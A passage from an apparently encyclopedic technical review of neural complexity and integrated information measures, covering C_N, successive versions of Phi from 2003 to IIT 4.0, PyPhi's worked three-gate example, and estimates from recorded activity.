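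Barnett and colleagues tested this on their ring of units, where spreading the connections out turns a local network into a random one, much as rewiring does in small-world models. Triangles, unlike reciprocal pairs, are most common at an intermediate stage. Neural complexity therefore peaks between local and random wiring only if the effect of triangles outweighs that of reciprocal pairs, which happens only under narrow conditions.

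Without rescaling, a network of one-way connections has an intermediate peak only if the average connection is inhibitory. Barnett and colleagues note that this excludes the mammalian cortex, where most connections are thought to be excitatory, but may include early sensory relays such as the olfactory bulb. If all connections run both ways, a peak is possible only when units have fewer than three connections on average.

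Rescaled networks required simulation, with 100,000 random networks of 30 units for each setting and four excitatory connections for every inhibitory one. A peak in complexity appeared in sparse networks but disappeared once units had more than about five connections each. In denser networks, the most local wiring had the highest complexity.

These results support part of the 1994 finding, that reciprocal connections and dense local groups raise C_N, but not the broader claim that small-world wiring maximises it. The calculations hold for weak coupling and linear units, and stronger or nonlinear interactions could change the ranking.

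The problem with the fifty pairs also arises under the same formulas. One network has 99 units in a single ring, with equal excitatory connections in both directions between neighbours. Another has 99 units in 33 separate triangles, with the same weights. Both have the same number of connections and reciprocal pairs, but only the second has triangles, so it has the higher C_N under weak coupling, even though no signal can pass from one triangle to another.

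Zamora-López and colleagues also object that networks evolved under selection for C_N had interconnected modules, as the cortex does, but lacked the densely interlinked hubs found in real brain maps. They argue that no one has shown that a higher C_N gives a network a greater capacity to segregate and integrate information, which the search assumes.

### Time and direction

Barnett and colleagues call the mutual information in C_N "static" because it relates the states of units at the same instant. Therefore, if all joint states are equally likely, the two units that copy each other at every step score zero, as does a ring of any size in which each unit passes its value to the next.

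The direction of influence has little effect on neural complexity (C_N), so a unit that drives a network and a unit that only receives input from it can have nearly the same effect on the score. Suppose a hub has weak one-way connections of weight w with ten other units. The approximation for weak coupling gives a C_N of 2.5w² nats whether the hub sends all ten connections or receives them all.

Shared input also raises the score. If n unconnected units all copy one on-off signal from outside, they score (n − 1)/2 bits, the same as units that keep one another in step. The 1994 simulations avoided this by leaving out external input, but a living brain receives it constantly.

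Barnett and colleagues expect their methods to extend to measures of directed flow such as causal density, which is based on how much the past of one part of a system helps predict the future of another.

### System size

The maximum possible C_N grows with the square of the number of units, so raw values are not comparable between systems of different sizes. A thousand identical units score 499.5 bits, while no system of 60 on-off units can score more than 450.

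Treating two unrelated systems as one gives a C_N larger than the sum of their separate scores. One pair of identical units has a C_N of 0.5 bits, but two such pairs with no connection between them have 1.67 bits, more than three times as much. For two unrelated 50-unit systems with equal scores, the combined score is almost four times that of either one.

Buzzi and Zambotti remove this effect by dividing C_N by (n + 1)/2. They prove that the rescaled measure is additive, meaning that two independent systems together score the sum of their separate scores. They point out that the 1994 paper did not need the factor because it did not compare systems of different sizes. On the new scale, n identical units score (n − 1)/(n + 1) bits, which stays below 1 bit at every size, while the maximum score grows in proportion to n. This is much closer to the original claim that complete synchrony scores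 low.

Olbrich, Bertschinger and Ay (2008), in *How should complexity scale with system size?*, considered what properties a measure of complexity should have. They examined how the complexity of a whole system relates to that of its subsystems, both for C_N and for excess entropy, an older measure associated with the physicist Peter Grassberger. Neither measure met all their requirements, but they concluded that a renormalised version of C_N "behaves reasonably well".

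Additivity makes comparisons between systems of different sizes fair, but it also means that complexity adds up across parts that aren't connected to each other. On the rescaled measure, the fifty separate pairs still score 16.7 bits out of a possible 24.8, and each further pair adds another third of a bit.

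## What does integrated information add to neural complexity?

The fifty separate pairs of units that score so highly on C_N have a Φ of zero, because Φ is measured across a system's weakest division, and a division that keeps every pair whole cuts no connections. Tononi and Sporns also based Φ on responses to noise instead of correlations in the system's own activity.

### Effective information

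The effective information from part A of a system to part B is the mutual information between the noise that replaces A's outputs and B's response:

EI(A→B) = I(Aᵐᵃˣ; B)

where Aᵐᵃˣ stands for A with its outputs at maximum entropy, meaning that they are as random as the units allow. B can't influence the noise, so any mutual information must come from effects of A on B. These effects need not be direct. In the scheme of Tononi and Sporns, A can also act on B through the rest of the system.

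Effective information can't exceed the maximum entropy of either part. If one on-off unit drives three others that all copy it, the effective information is 1 bit towards the three and 0 bits back. It is also zero if A always produces the same response in B, however strong that response is. Tononi adds the two directions to get a single value for a division:

EI(A↔B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The early calculations used linear Gaussian networks like those of 1994, in which the number of bits depends on the noise. If one unit drives another with weight w, the injected signal has variance P, and the receiving unit's own noise has variance N, the effective information is ½ log₂(1 + w²P/N). With w = 1 and P = 100,000N, a single connection carries 8.3 bits. Values from such simulations are therefore comparable only between networks with the same noise settings.

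### The weakest division and the main complex

A system integrates no information if the effective information across some division into two parts is zero, as it is for every division of the camera chip. If the lowest value is small but positive, it limits how much the system can integrate as a whole. The division with the lowest value, after a correction for the sizes of the parts, is the minimum information partition, and Φ is the effective information across it. The correction causes problems, described below.

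Tononi and Sporns tested Φ on eight units with a fixed total connection weight, which they spread more or less widely among the units. When each unit connected only to itself, Φ was zero, as C_N would be, because the units were independent. Φ peaked at an intermediate spread, where units interacted in varied ways, and was low when the connections were nearly uniform.

The more important difference is that Φ can be used to decide which units belong together. C_N measures the complexity of whatever set of units a researcher chooses. Tononi and Sporns instead searched all 247 subsets of two or more units in their eight-unit system, and all 3,025 ways of dividing those subsets in two, then ranked the subsets by Φ. A subset counts as a complex if its Φ is above zero and no larger subset containing it has a higher Φ. Tononi calls the complex with the highest Φ the main complex.

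In one of Tononi's simulations, 16 units formed a main complex with a Φ of 72 bits. The units were divided into two halves, linked by connections like those of the corpus callosum. Adding a single unit that sent signals to all the others produced a larger complex with a Φ of only 10 bits. The extra unit was only weakly integrated with the others, so it fell outside the main complex even though it influenced every unit inside. When Tononi cut the connections between the halves, the main complex split into two complexes of eight units each.

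Balduzzi and Tononi later defined a main complex as any complex whose subsets all have lower Φ, so a system can have several main complexes. Complexes can also overlap.

### The 2008 definition

The 2003 measure gives one number for a system's capacity. Balduzzi and Tononi wanted a value for each state the system enters, and they measured how precisely the present state specifies the state one step earlier. They kept the name effective information but applied it to what a whole system specifies about its own past. The earlier papers had applied it to the effect of one part on another.

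The calculation starts by treating all previous states as equally likely. For n on-off units, this uncertainty is n bits. The experimenter sets the system to each state in turn, records what follows, and uses Bayes' rule to find how likely each previous state is, given the present state x₁:

p(x₀ | x₁) = p(x₁ | x₀) / Σ p(x₁ | x₀′)

where the sum runs over all possible previous states x₀′. Effective information is the drop in uncertainty, n − H(X₀ | x₁).

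Their example has three units, each of which switches on only if the other two were both on. State 001 can only have come from 110, so entering it rules out seven of the eight possible previous states and generates 3 bits of effective information. Four different states lead to 000, so entering that state generates only 1 bit. If the units always switch on, or switch on and off at random, the present state rules out no previous states and the effective information is zero.

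The next step repeats the calculation for each part of a partition, treating all input from outside the part as noise. Each part then specifies its own previous states, and multiplying these probabilities gives the best account of the past that the parts can provide separately. The loss across the partition is the distance between this account and that of the whole:

φ(x₁; P) = D[ p(X₀ | x₁) ‖ Πₖ p(M₀ᵏ | m₁ᵏ) ]

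Here Mᵏ is the kth part and m₁ᵏ is its present state. D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence: D[p ‖ q] = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same. Φ for the state x₁ is this loss at the minimum information partition.

Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate the choice of partition with two separate pairs of units, where the units in each pair copy each other. The whole system generates 4 bits. Separating the pairs loses 0 bits, because each pair specifies its own previous state and together they specify everything that the whole does. A partition that splits both pairs loses 4 bits. *On a model for integrated information* (Epasto and Nardelli, 2010) generalizes the result for the separate pairs, proving that the loss is zero between any two parts that do not affect each other.

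Integrated information (Φ) depends on a network's current state, so it can change while the wiring stays the same. Balduzzi and Tononi studied networks in which a unit fires if it receives two or more spikes. Φ was highest at intermediate activity, low when no units were firing, and zero or close to it when all of them were. When every unit fires, the parts already specify the previous state, so the whole adds little or nothing.

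### Deriving whole-minus-sum Φ

Averaging the 2008 loss over all present states gives a simpler formula. For one state, the relative entropy expands to

Σ p(x₀ | x₁) log₂ p(x₀ | x₁) − Σₖ Σ p(x₀ | x₁) log₂ p(m₀ᵏ | m₁ᵏ)

where the sums without a subscript run over all previous states. Averaged over x₁, the first term becomes −H(X₀ | X₁), minus the uncertainty about the previous state that remains when the present one is known. Each logarithm in the second term depends only on the states of one part, so averaging turns it into that part's own remaining uncertainty. The average loss is therefore

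Σₖ H(M₀ᵏ | M₁ᵏ) − H(X₀ | X₁)

All previous states are equally likely, so the units start out independent and H(X₀) equals the sum of the parts' entropies H(M₀ᵏ). Adding H(X₀) and subtracting that sum changes nothing, and the terms regroup into mutual information:

I(X₀; X₁) − Σₖ I(M₀ᵏ; M₁ᵏ)

This is the time-delayed mutual information of the whole minus that of its parts. Its value at the minimum information partition is whole-minus-sum Φ. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* describes it as how much the system predicts about its future minus how much its parts predict about theirs. Mutual information is symmetric, so the value is the same whether the present predicts the future or specifies the past.

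The derivation assumes that the noise replaces the states of the units outside a part. Balduzzi and Tononi put separate noise on each connection instead, which gives a different result when one outside unit feeds two units inside the part. Barrett and Seth put noise on the states because this is simpler and, they report, the choice does not affect the measure's qualitative behaviour.

Epasto and Nardelli subtract the values for the parts from the value for the whole for each state, instead of using the relative entropy. In the three-unit example, with noise on the states and a partition that separates the third unit from the other two, the relative entropy is 3.32 bits for state 001 and 0.82 bits for 000, while the subtraction gives 2.92 and 0.92 bits. The two formulas have the same average over all states, 1.20 bits in this example, but can differ for a particular state.

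### Three small networks

The two units that swap states at every step have a C_N of 0. Together they have 2 bits of time-delayed mutual information and neither unit alone has any, so their whole-minus-sum Φ is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits.

In another network, unit A takes a random value of 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, and units B and C both copy A's last value. B and C are always equal and A's current value is independent of theirs, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. A single unit has 1 bit and a pair has 5/3 bits on average, so C_N is (1 − 2/3) + (5/3 − 4/3) = 2/3 of a bit. The whole network has 1 bit of time-delayed mutual information, because B and C equal A's last value. A partition that separates C from A and B loses none of this information. A and B together still have 1 bit, because B equals A's last value, and C alone has 0. Whole-minus-sum Φ is therefore 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

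The chain is the same network without C, so only B holds A's previous value. Together, the two units carry 1 bit of information about their past, but neither unit's current value carries any information about its own past. Whole-minus-sum Φ is therefore 1 bit. C_N is 0 because A's current value is independent of the previous value held in B.

| Network | C_N | 2004 Φ | Whole-minus-sum Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
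| Two units swap states | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A random unit drives two followers | 0.67 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A random unit drives one follower | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The 2004 column uses Tononi's formula, which measures the response at one step to noise injected at the step before. It differs from whole-minus-sum Φ only for the two followers. Separating C from A removes A's influence on C, a loss of 1 bit by the 2004 formula. Nothing is lost by the 2008 formula, because C's record of the past only duplicates B's. Balduzzi and Tononi accept this consequence. When they attach a copying unit to each of the three units in their earlier example, the six units together have a Φ of zero, while the original three still generate 3 bits in state 001. They compare the copying units to photodiodes that take a snapshot.

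Adding a unit can remove integration without removing any connection. The chain has 1 bit of integrated information, and attaching a second follower reduces the whole network's value to 0. The pairs A–B and A–C are still complexes of 1 bit each, and they overlap at A. Duplicated information can even make the subtraction negative when researchers calculate it from observed activity. That can't happen when all previous states are equally likely, because the result is then an average of relative entropies, which are never negative.

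The chain raises a different objection, because it scores 1 bit although B has no effect on A. Balduzzi and Tononi accepted that networks in which signals flow only forwards can have high Φ, though they described them as inefficient. Later versions of the theory do not allow this. *System Integrated Information* requires every part both to affect the rest of the system and to be affected by it. It tests this with partitions that can cut only a part's inputs or only its outputs. Cutting A's inputs changes nothing, since it has none, so the chain scores 0.

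### The normalisation

The information crossing a division in each direction can't exceed what the smaller part can hold. Separating a single on-off unit from the rest can therefore lose at most 2 bits, 1 in each direction, while cutting a large network in half can lose many more. Barrett and Seth point out that without a correction for this, most systems would have a very unbalanced minimum information partition and a trivially small Φ.

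Tononi therefore divides the effective information by the maximum entropy of the smaller part before looking for the lowest value. Mediano and colleagues give the general form from 2008, for a partition into r parts:

K(P) = (r − 1) × the entropy of the smallest part

The minimum information partition is the one with the lowest loss divided by K, but Φ is that partition's loss without the division. Barrett and Seth explain that the theory treats Φ as a physically meaningful quantity, so its value has to be an actual amount of information.

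A problem can arise, for example, in a ring of on-off units where every unit except A copies the last value of the unit before it. A takes the exclusive-or of the last values of the unit before it and an extra unit, E, which is set by a fair coin toss at every step. Separating E from the ring always loses 1 bit, because A's state then gives no information about the combination of its two inputs. Cutting the ring into two equal arcs always loses 2 bits, one for each place where the cut interrupts the copying.

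| Units in the ring | Loss from separating E, divided by K | Loss from halving the ring, divided by K | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 1 bit |
| 6 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 2 bits |

These values are based only on divisions into two parts, and no other such division has a lower normalised loss. At four units the two normalised losses tie, and the 2008 rule selects the partition with the smaller actual loss. Φ doubles between four and six units although the actual losses from both cuts stay the same. In the larger rings, Φ is 2 bits even though separating E would lose only 1 bit, so it is not the smallest possible loss from a division.

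Dropping the normalisation would give 1 bit for every ring, but then one random input unit would determine the result for a network of any size. Both options have drawbacks, and researchers have not settled on one, though some later measures leave out the normalisation. Mediano and colleagues avoided the question in their comparison by considering only divisions into equal halves, which would rule out separating a single unit from a larger network. Balduzzi and Tononi also count the undivided system as a candidate partition, which ensures that Φ never exceeds n bits, but in most of their examples they search only divisions into two.

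### What the minimum and the interventions cost

A ring of any size in which every unit copies its neighbour has a Φ of 2 bits, the same as two units that swap states. Yet dividing a 100-unit ring into random halves interrupts the copying in about 50 places and loses about 50 bits. Because Φ is the minimum loss over all divisions, it shows that the ring has a weak point, but not how much the units depend on one another elsewhere. Averaging the time-delayed loss over many divisions would show this difference and keep the direction of time, but it would no longer test whether the system is a single whole.

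Calculating C_N for Gaussian signals requires only a covariance matrix. The 2003 measure requires researchers to perturb any chosen subset of units, repeatedly and reversibly, which Barrett and Seth consider infeasible for non-trivial systems except in simulation. The 2008 measure requires the probability of every transition between states. Ten on-off units have 1,024 starting states, each with 1,024 possible successors. Barrett and Seth note that researchers could estimate these probabilities by observation alone, but only if the system visits every state many times.

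For many biological signals, even unlimited data would not be enough to calculate integrated information. A continuous variable that can take any real value has no unique maximum-entropy distribution, so the calculation has no agreed starting point. If a system's future also depends on states before the latest one, the experimenter has to decide what those earlier states were. Barrett and Seth list three options: randomise all past states, set all but the latest to zero, or randomise one and let a model of the system generate the others. They see no clear reason to prefer any of them.

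Their own solution is to use the distribution of states that the system actually visits. They argue that the number then measures the process taking place in the system rather than the system's capacity. The assumption behind the last step of the derivation also no longer holds, because units that are not independent have a joint entropy smaller than the sum of the parts' entropies. The expression with conditional entropies and the one with mutual information therefore give different values, and Mediano and colleagues regard both as equally valid counterparts of the 2008 measure.

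## How do the causal versions of the theory calculate Φ?

Version 3.0 of integrated information theory, set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), kept the interventions of the 2008 measure and made the calculation more elaborate. It considers the possible effects of the present state as well as its possible causes, and it assigns values to every group of units inside a system. Φ is how much of this inner structure the least damaging cut destroys, where a cut severs connections in one direction only.

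*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) describes a software package that carries out the whole procedure, and demonstrates it on a system of three logic gates from the 2014 paper. Each gate's state depends on the states of the other two one step earlier. Gate A is an OR gate, which is on if at least one of B and C was on. Gate B is an AND gate, which is on if both A and C were on. Gate C is an exclusive-or gate, which is on if exactly one of A and B was on. The calculation is for the state 100, in which A is on and B and C are off.

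### The matrix and what it assumes

The only input that PyPhi needs is the transition probability matrix, a table of the probability of every next state given every present state. These gates contain no randomness, so each present state has one certain successor:

| Present state of A, B, C | Next state |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 101 | 111 |
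| 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 |

Version 3.0 obtains these probabilities by intervention and treats all previous states as equally likely, as the 2008 measure did.

This starting point rests on strong assumptions. Units must have a finite number of states, and PyPhi, as described in 2017, accepts only units with two states. Time must advance in steps. The system must have the Markov property, meaning that its next state depends on its present state and not on earlier ones. The matrix must also be complete, so the researcher has to know what would follow even from states the system never enters.

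The last assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the present state is fixed, each unit's next state must be independent of the others' next states. The theory requires this because it does not allow units to influence one another within a single step. Suppose two units always agree because both follow the same coin toss within the step. Each is on half the time, so independence would give each of the four joint states a probability of a quarter, but only two of them ever occur. PyPhi rejects a transition matrix like this. The researcher would have to include the coin as a third unit, whose state affects the other two one step later. The assumption also saves space, because PyPhi can store just each unit's own probability of being on for each present state. Ten units then need 10,240 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

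### Small φ

In version 3.0, a mechanism is any group of units in the system, from a single unit to all of them. A purview is a group of units whose previous or next states the mechanism constrains. A system of three units has seven possible mechanisms and seven possible purviews.

The cause repertoire of a mechanism over a purview is the probability of each previous state of the purview, given the mechanism's present state. The effect repertoire is the corresponding probability for each next state. To find the effect repertoire, the experimenter holds the mechanism in its present state, sets all the other units at random and observes the purview one step later. To find the cause repertoire, the experimenter sets the purview at random, observes the mechanism one step later and applies Bayes' rule.

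The mechanism BC, with both gates off, constrains the previous states of A and B. C is an exclusive-or gate and is off, so A and B must have been equal. If both were off, B would certainly be off now. If both were on, B would be off now only if C had been off, which happens half the time when C is set at random. The two possibilities therefore have weights of 1 and ½, which normalize to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

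To test whether B and C specify this jointly, the algorithm divides the mechanism and its purview into parts, replaces the connections between the parts with noise and calculates the repertoire again. It tries every division and keeps the one that changes the repertoire least, the minimum information partition. For BC, that partition cuts B off and leaves C alone to constrain A and B:

| Previous state of A and B | Probability given B and C together | Probability after the partition |
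|---|---|---|
| Both off | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Only A on | 0 | 0 |
| Only B on | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Small φ is the distance between these two distributions. Version 3.0 uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move between states, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the number of units that differ between the two states, and the distance is the smallest possible total. Here, a probability of 1/6 has to move between "both off" and "both on", which differ in two units, so φ is 1/3.

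A mechanism can have many purviews, and the algorithm keeps only the one with the highest φ for causes and the one with the highest φ for effects. For the causes of BC, that purview is AB. For the mechanism ABC, the present state 100 makes the next state 001 certain. When the effect purview includes all three units, the partition that changes the effect distribution least replaces the inputs of gate B with noise. An AND gate with random inputs is off three quarters of the time, so this partition moves only a quarter of the probability and φ is 1/4. Leaving B out of the purview raises φ to 1/2, so the algorithm takes A and C as the effect purview of ABC.

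A mechanism's own φ is the smaller of its best cause value and its best effect value. Gate A is on, so B and C can't both have been off, and the other three combinations each have probability 1/3. The best partition separates A from one of its two inputs. This gives the impossible combination a probability of 1/6, so the cause φ is 1/6. On the effect side, A being on raises the probability that B comes on from 1/4 to 1/2, so the effect φ is 1/4. A's φ is therefore 1/6. Oizumi and colleagues take the minimum because, for the system, a unit that receives signals from it but has no effect on it might as well not exist.

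### Big Φ

Oizumi and colleagues call a mechanism whose φ is above zero a concept, and they call the full set of concepts the system's cause–effect structure. Six of the seven mechanisms in the example are concepts. The exception is AC, because B is the only gate that receives input from both A and C. C is off, which already forces B off, so adding A changes nothing.

The algorithm next cuts the whole system by dividing the units into two parts and replacing all connections from one part to the other with noise. It leaves the connections in the opposite direction intact and recalculates every concept. A system of three units has six such cuts. Φ is the distance between the intact structure and the cut structure, for the cut that changes the structure least. The 2008 measure divided by the size of the parts when choosing its partition, but version 3.0 does not.

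For the three gates, that cut severs the connections from A and B to C. The concepts of A and B survive, since neither depends on signals entering C. The other four disappear. Each adds its φ multiplied by the distance of its repertoires, causes and effects together, from those of a mechanism that constrains nothing:

| Lost concept | φ | Distance | φ × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
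| AB | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| BC | 1/3 | 5/4 | 0.42 |
| ABC | 1/2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The total is 1.92, the Φ of the example in the 2014 paper, which Mayner and colleagues reproduce with PyPhi. For C and AB, several purviews tie for the highest φ. Using the largest of them gives 1.92, and any other choice gives a lower total.

Φ in this version is thus no longer a difference between two amounts of mutual information. A concept contributes more to Φ the harder it is to reduce to its parts and the more it narrows the possible states, and losing many concepts raises Φ more than losing one. Φ also depends on the system's current state, so the same gates can have a different Φ in another state.

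Finally, the algorithm repeats the calculation for every subset of units, holding the units outside the subset in their current states as background conditions. The subset with the highest Φ is a complex, and every subset that overlaps it is excluded, even if its Φ is well above zero. The 2008 rules allowed complexes to overlap. In the example, the three gates together (ABC) have the highest Φ. Oizumi and colleagues also place the gates in a larger network, where a five-unit group that includes them has a small positive Φ. This group is excluded because ABC has a higher Φ, but its other two units form a minor complex.

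All these searches grow exponentially with the number of units, which keeps exact calculation to very small systems.

### Why a feedforward network scores zero

A network is strongly connected if a signal can travel from any unit to any other by following the direction of the connections. Any system that is not strongly connected has a Φ of zero, regardless of what its units compute or what state they are in.

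The proof uses only the one-way cuts. Suppose no path leads from unit i to unit j. Unit i and every unit it can reach form a group that no connection leaves, because the unit at the far end of such a connection would also be reachable from i. The group does not contain j, so it is not the whole system. The cut that severs all connections from the group to the rest therefore removes nothing, so every concept is the same before and after, and the distance between the two structures is zero. Φ is the smallest distance over all cuts, and no distance is negative, so Φ is zero.

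In a feedforward network, signals never return to a unit they have left, so no group of two or more units is strongly connected. Every such group, including the whole network, has a Φ of zero. The smallest example is the chain of one random unit and one follower. To save computation, PyPhi skips any subset that is not strongly connected.

Oizumi and colleagues defend the rule with the example of an employee who transcribes the recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects the employee, but if the employee cannot give feedback, the board works exactly as it would without the employee. They conclude that the employee is not really part of the board. This is a reasonable way to define a unit's membership in a system, but it is a much stronger claim that a feedforward network integrates nothing, since its output units may combine signals from every input. Φ is zero for a feedforward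 network because the theory counts only influence that runs both ways, so measuring the network more accurately would not change the result. The result does not depend on the network's behaviour either, because a feedforward network can produce the same outputs as a recurrent one with a high Φ.

### Intrinsic information and the ibit in version 4.0

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* replaces the earth mover's distance with a measure called intrinsic information. Its proponents wanted a measure that the theory's postulates would determine uniquely. For the effect of a present state s on a possible next state s′ it is

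ii(s, s′) = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p(s′)]

where p(s′) is the probability of s′ if all present states are equally likely. The logarithm, called informativeness, measures how far the present state raises the probability of s′ above chance. The factor in front, selectivity, is the probability of s′ itself. The system's effect state is the s′ with the highest value, and the other possible next states drop out of the calculation.

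Intrinsic information is a single probability multiplied by a logarithm, so it does not add up as ordinary information does, and the 2023 paper gives it a separate unit, the intrinsic bit or ibit. If a system fixes the next state of a single on-off unit, that state has a probability of 1 against a chance level of ½, which gives 1 ibit. If the system also includes a second unit whose next state is completely random, the best joint state has a probability of ½ against a chance level of ¼, so the intrinsic information falls to ½ × log₂ 2, or 0.5 ibits. The mutual information would still be 1 bit. Including useless units therefore lowers a system's intrinsic information.

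In the formula for causes, selectivity is the probability, given by Bayes' rule, that s′ was the previous state, and informativeness measures how much s′ raises the probability of the present state. When the three gates are in state 100, their next state is certain to be 001. Only one of the eight states leads to 001, so its chance level is 1/8 and the effect side has log₂ 8, or 3 ibits. Two states, 110 and 001, lead to 100. Each has a probability of ½ of having been the previous state, and the chance level of 100 is 2/8, so the cause side has ½ × log₂ 4, or 1 ibit.

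### System φ

Version 4.0 also changes the order of the calculation. It first asks how irreducible the whole system is, and only then looks inside it. A cut divides the system into two or more parts and replaces the inputs of each part, its outputs or both with noise. The loss on the effect side is

φₑ = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s)]

where p_cut is the probability of the same state after the cut, and a negative result counts as zero. The loss on the cause side has the same form. System φ, written φₛ, is the smaller of the two at the minimum partition.

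To choose that partition, the algorithm divides each loss by the largest value it could have in any system cut in the same way, which equals the number of possible connections that the cut affects. This brings back normalisation, but the reported φₛ is again the undivided loss.

For the three gates, the cause side determines φₛ. If a cut replaces both inputs of gate A with noise, A is on three quarters of the time, and the loss is ½ × log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 ibits. Cutting the inputs of B gives the same loss, and cutting the inputs of both gives 0.42 ibits. Dividing each loss by the number of connections affected (2, 2 and 4) gives 0.10 for all three cuts, which is lower than for any other cut. The 2023 rule breaks ties by choosing the cut with the largest undivided loss, so φₛ is 0.42 ibits.

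This is far from the 1.92 of version 3.0, but the two numbers measure different things. The older value is the summed loss of four concepts, each weighted by how far its repertoires lie from chance. The newer one compares the probabilities of a single state before and after a cut.

Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, calculated both versions on the same systems. They trained simulated agents to steer around a track without touching its walls, with internal models of two, three or four on-off units, and ran 1,000 agents of each size. The 3.0 value and the φₛ of version 4.0 each correlated with the 4.0 version of big Φ, so at these sizes, agents that score higher in one version tend to score higher in the other. Langer and colleagues consider even a weak correlation surprising, given how differently the versions are calculated, and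 take it as a sign that the theory is consistent to some degree. But the values lay on vastly different scales, so a threshold or typical value from version 3.0 can't be applied to version 4.0.

System φ also determines which units form a complex. In a six-unit example from the 2023 paper, the full network has a φₛ of 0.15 ibits and a subset of four units has 0.27, so those four form a complex and the full network is excluded. The algorithm then searches the remaining two units for further complexes. Unlike version 3.0, the 2023 version allows a single unit to be a complex.

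Strong connectivity is still a requirement, for the same reason as in version 3.0.

### Distinctions, relations and the new big Φ

Version 4.0 first finds a complex and then evaluates the mechanisms inside it. A mechanism with an irreducible cause and effect is called a distinction, rather than a concept as in version 3.0. The steps are the same as in version 3.0, except that intrinsic information replaces the earth mover's distance, and the cause and effect states specified by a distinction must agree with those specified by the whole system. For example, a mechanism that specifies that gate A is off does not count if the whole system specifies that A is on.

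The main addition is relations, which link two or more distinctions whose causes or effects include the same units in the same states. The φ of each distinction is divided evenly among the units in its cause and effect. The φ of the relation is the smallest of these per-unit shares, multiplied by the number of units in the overlap. For example, one distinction might have a φ of 0.3 ibits spread over three units and another 0.4 ibits over two. Their shares are 0.1 and 0.2 ibits per unit, so if they overlap on one unit, the relation has a φ of 0.1 ibits.

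Big Φ is the sum of the φ values of all distinctions and all relations. This sum requires no further cut, because each φ value has already been calculated using its own partition. Φ therefore changed meaning between 2014 and 2023, from a loss across a cut to a total. The closest counterpart of the old quantity is φₛ, which is still calculated across the whole system's weakest cut.

The new sum can become enormous because any set of distinctions may be related. Six units allow up to 63 distinctions, and 63 distinctions allow about 9 × 10¹⁸ sets. The 2023 paper compares two six-unit networks with similar noise. One is a ring in which each unit copies the one before it. Its φₛ is 1.74 ibits, not much below the 2 bits of a noiseless copying ring in the 2008 version. Only single units form distinctions in the ring, and few of these are related, so its Φ is 7.65 ibits. The other network is a lattice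 of units with varied connections. It has 27 distinctions out of a possible 63 and more than 1.5 million relations among them. Its Φ is 11,452 ibits, and almost all of the difference from the ring comes from relations.

Another example shows how much Φ depends on states that the system could enter but hasn't. In a network of five units, Φ is 22.26 ibits when unit E is on and somewhat lower when E is off. If E is instead fixed in the off position, Φ drops to 3.35 ibits. A recording would look the same whether a unit is off or stuck off, and only the transition probability matrix distinguishes the two cases.

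### Revisions since 2023

*Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, by Mayner and colleagues, argues that the 2023 formula measures only one of the two quantities it should. The paper calls that quantity intrinsic specification and adds a second, intrinsic differentiation, which measures how far the system itself keeps alternative states possible. Intrinsic information becomes the smaller of the two, on both the cause and the effect side. A system needs some randomness to have alternatives and some reliability to select one of them, so the highest values lie between full determinism and pure noise.

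The revision reduces the intrinsic information of the three gates, the standard worked example of version 3.0, from 1 ibit to 0. This is because the gates' next state is certain, which leaves no alternative on the effect side.

Published values now need a label giving the exact formula. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a critical review from April, describes version 4.0 as current and lists its outputs as φₛ, the cause–effect structure and Φ. In October, *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) instead used the revised intrinsic information, but kept ibits as the unit and still required strong connectivity.

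Mathematicians have begun to check results about the formalism by computer. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) describes networks that meet every requirement of version 4.0, including exclusion, and whose integrated information can be arbitrarily large. Its proofs are written in Lean 4, a language that lets software verify each step. Two of its theorems began as conjectures suggested by PyPhi calculations. Such proofs cover networks of any size, but only those regular enough for a general argument. For an arbitrary network, the only way to calculate Φ exactly is still to use the matrix and carry out the searches.

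## Do the versions estimated from recorded activity agree?

The versions estimated from recorded activity mostly disagree. No recording of a brain supplies the complete transition probability matrix, so Barrett and Seth kept the averaged 2008 formulas but used the states found in the recording instead of treating all past states as equally likely. That assumption would be unrealistic for a brain anyway. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, the physicist Max Tegmark notes that it would have typical neurons firing about half the time, far more than in an epileptic seizure.

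Versions estimated from recordings assume that the signal's statistics stay constant. Mediano and colleagues argue that long recordings seldom meet this condition and that short ones may miss many of the system's states.

### Six measures and two requirements

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, require that integrated information never be negative and never exceed the time-delayed mutual information of the whole system, called the total information below. The 2008 measure meets both requirements.

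Whole-minus-sum Φ fails the first requirement when researchers calculate it from observed activity. Tegmark gives the example of two bits that never change and are always equal. The pair carries 1 bit of information about its past, as does each bit alone, so Φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. A later revision fixes this by adding the duplicated information back.

Stochastic interaction, written Φ̃, comes from the other form of the 2008 formula. With X₀ for the earlier state, X₁ for the later one and Mᵏ for the kth part, it is

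Φ̃ = Σₖ H(M₀ᵏ | M₁ᵏ) − H(X₀ | X₁)

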